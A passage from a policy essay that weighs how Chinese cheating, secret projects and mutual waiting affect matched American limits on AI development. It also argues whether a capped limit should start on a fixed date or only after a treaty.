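If Beijing promised to match an American limit and then cheated, the damage would depend on the limit and on how soon Washington noticed. If detection took six months, America would lose about one month of its lead under limit C before it could respond. Under a full halt it would lose about four, leaving it less than three months ahead. Cheating is therefore a strong objection to a matched halt without good inspection, but a fairly weak one to a matched cap. Washington could also reduce the damage by ending its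 own limit when China refused an inspection, without waiting for proof of a violation.

A secret project is a bigger problem for a treaty meant to last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and racing again.

Matching also has the opposite weakness. If each country waits for the other to act first, neither acts, and each can cite the other's inaction as its reason. One remedy is to make limits unconditional when they would barely reduce the American lead. A testing and disclosure law that shortens the lead by a day and a half doesn't need China's consent, and delaying it until there is a treaty would give up a real benefit to save only that day and a half.

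For limits that would take more from America's lead, it matters whether the limit starts by default. If a cap starts on a fixed date and ends if the lead gets too short, the burden of proof is on those who want to stop it. A cap that starts only after China signs an agreement puts the burden on those who want to start it, and gives Beijing a veto over American safety law. A cap that shortens the lead by about two months in its first year is a plausible candidate for a fixed start date, since America could end it well before China caught up. An open-ended halt would use up the lead so much faster that America should either make it conditional on a Chinese halt or set an end date.
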